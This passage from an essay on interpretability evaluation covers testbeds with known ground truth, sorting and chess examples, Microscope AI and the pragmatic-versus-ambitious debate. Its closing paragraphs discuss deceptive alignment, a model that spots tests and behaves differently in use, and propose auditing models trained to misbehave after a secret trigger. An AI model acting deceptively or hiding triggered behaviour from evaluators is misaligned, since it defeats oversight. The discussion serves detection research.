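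It is often hard to know which inputs to try. Random lists of 16 numbers, for example, would almost never have revealed that some sorting networks fail on consecutive numbers. Lee and colleagues hope that interpretability can suggest such tests in advance. If researchers found that a model's features for gender and profession were entangled, they could test it on sentences about female doctors before anyone had noticed a bias. The bracket-matching networks provide some evidence for this, since attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings usually predicted which rule a network would follow on new ones.

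But an interpretation can fail on new inputs too. Lee and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests, which researchers identified from chat-format text and which did not carry over to ordinary web text. A description of a mechanism, like a behavioural rule, needs a stated range of inputs. Knowing all the weights can extend that range, as in the hand-written network for greatest common divisors, where the number of steps determines which pairs are too large for the network.

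The builders of a testbed can score a method's predictions about new kinds of input with only task-level ground truth on a wider set of inputs. They need the network's answers on those inputs, which they can withhold until the method has made its predictions. People who later use the method may be unable to get those answers, and so may have to rely on an account of the mechanism.

### The procedure and its rivals

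Task-level ground truth can refute a claim about the procedure a network uses, because a proposed procedure that gives different answers from the network must be wrong. But it cannot confirm the claim when another procedure gives the same answers. A testbed for such claims therefore needs networks that do the same task in different ways, like the permutation detectors, and a level of detail, fixed in advance, for describing their procedures.

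The claim that no other procedure is at work is more useful when it means that no other part of the network makes a contribution the account leaves out. Testing this requires knowledge of the parts outside the described circuit. The claim could also mean that no other description of the network is true, but a testbed should not demand this, because the small XOR network matched two formulas at once.

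A compiled network provides this knowledge, since its unused components output zero. InterpBench provides less of it, because some of its spare components seem to supply constants that the planted circuit needs. A list of the planted components may therefore omit part of what makes the network work. Proving that no other set of components would be enough can also take a lot of work, as it did when He and colleagues certified that no pair of attention heads was enough.

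Microscope AI depends on a claim of this kind, because its safety check is supposed to show that the model performs no optimisation anywhere. The check also needs a definition of optimisation that separates it from prediction, and there may not be a clean one. To predict which action would work best in a situation, a model may have to search through the possible actions.

A testbed for the check could follow the design of the permutation detectors, with some networks that search for an answer and others that look it up in a stored table. Both kinds would have to give the same answers. If a method reported a search in both kinds, or in neither, its finding no search in an ordinary model would not be evidence that the model doesn't search.

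### True of the network, true of the world

The planted beliefs about baking cakes show why a correct account of a network isn't enough for knowledge of the world. Even if a method recovers such a belief perfectly, the belief is still false. Modular addition gives a minor example of the reverse. Someone who assumed that Model A followed the clock procedure would have been wrong about the network, but the trigonometric identities in that account would still be true.

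Chess is convenient for extraction because people can check an idea on the board. In one of the study's puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour prepares a queen sacrifice that leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 and losing if it isn't. Another chess program can check this without using AlphaZero's activations.

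Matching AlphaZero's move is a less direct test of whether an idea is good. The two versions that disagreed about the starting positions differed by 75 points in Elo, the standard measure of chess strength, so the stronger one should score only about 61% of the points in games between them. Its choice is probably better on average, but not in every position.

When people can't check a rule directly, they can sometimes infer its accuracy from the network's. Let r be the rule's answer, f the network's and y the truth. Then

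P(r ≠ y) ≤ P(r ≠ f) + P(f ≠ y),

because the rule can be wrong only where it differs from the network or where the network is wrong. If the network is right in 97% of cases and the rule matches it in 95%, the rule is right in at least 92%. Nobody has to know the mechanism for this to work.

The inequality holds only if all three probabilities refer to the same kind of case. Microscope AI is supposed to guide decisions, and acting on those decisions can create situations that were rare or absent in the data. For example, a hospital that changes who receives a treatment also changes the connection between treatment and recovery that a model may have learned. A rule that was accurate on the old records may then give bad advice, even if it describes the model perfectly.

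Olah, quoted in Hubinger's post, says that visualising a network's representations teaches people "just as much, perhaps more, about the data itself". But the data can differ from the world. In the imaginary translation example, a model that learned that all doctors are men would have learned something true about its training sentences. Researchers would have to look beyond both the network and the data to find out whether it is true of doctors.

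### Is a usable theory enough?

Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of the mechanism, from pragmatic interpretability, which uses proxy tasks (measurable stand-ins for a practical goal). Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for the pragmatic approach in a 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. On this view, researchers should judge methods by what they let people do, and a correct and usable theory is valuable regardless of how the network works.

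Several cases support this. A grandmaster can use an idea from AlphaZero without knowing which units produced it. In *Pando*, a rule with a wrong field sometimes predicts a model's decisions better than one that is correct but incomplete. Lee and colleagues argue for higher standards, but they also cite Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on code. Strengthening some of Sieve's features improved a language model's work on regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text.

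A practical test also leaves researchers less room to argue that a doubtful result is a success. They can defend a doubtful circuit by changing the level of detail at which it has to match, but whether a player found the move doesn't depend on a choice like that.

Opponents object that without knowing the mechanism, nobody can tell whether a method reads a network or merely fits its outputs. This worry is justified, since *Pando*'s tree vote nearly matched the best tool on models with misleading explanations. For a pragmatist, that result is a reason to use the tree vote. It is a problem only for someone who treats the tool's accuracy as proof that it has read the model. Comparing the tool with a strong black-box baseline is enough to expose the problem, but a method that beats the baseline may still describe the mechanism incorrectly.

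Lee and colleagues also argue that accuracy on familiar inputs is a poor reason to trust a model on unfamiliar ones. They want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The sorting networks support their argument, since networks with perfect scores on ordinary lists later failed in different ways. But a partial account of a mechanism can mislead people about new inputs as badly as a behavioural rule can. For example, needing a second attention layer predicted better performance on longer lists when the task was sorting, but worse performance when it was finding a minimum.

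They rate sparse autoencoders, attention patterns, probes and concept bottleneck models (networks trained to pass their answers through concepts that experts have named) against the three standards. None of the four meets them all. Their argument supports seeking mechanism-level evidence, but it does little to justify trusting the mechanistic accounts that these methods now produce.

The pragmatic position is more convincing when people can easily check results and an occasional mistake does little harm. It is weaker when a model might behave differently in use than in testing. Barez and colleagues warn that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals during training but would pursue others later. If such a model can recognise a test, black-box baselines and unusual test inputs may not reveal what it would do outside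 the test.

Researchers can still build a practical test for this case by training some models to misbehave only after a secret trigger, leaving others unaltered, and checking whether a method can tell them apart without access to the trigger, much as in the auditing game. They would need to know only what each model does when the trigger appears. A method that passed could detect that kind of planted behaviour, but its explanation of how the trigger works could still be wrong.
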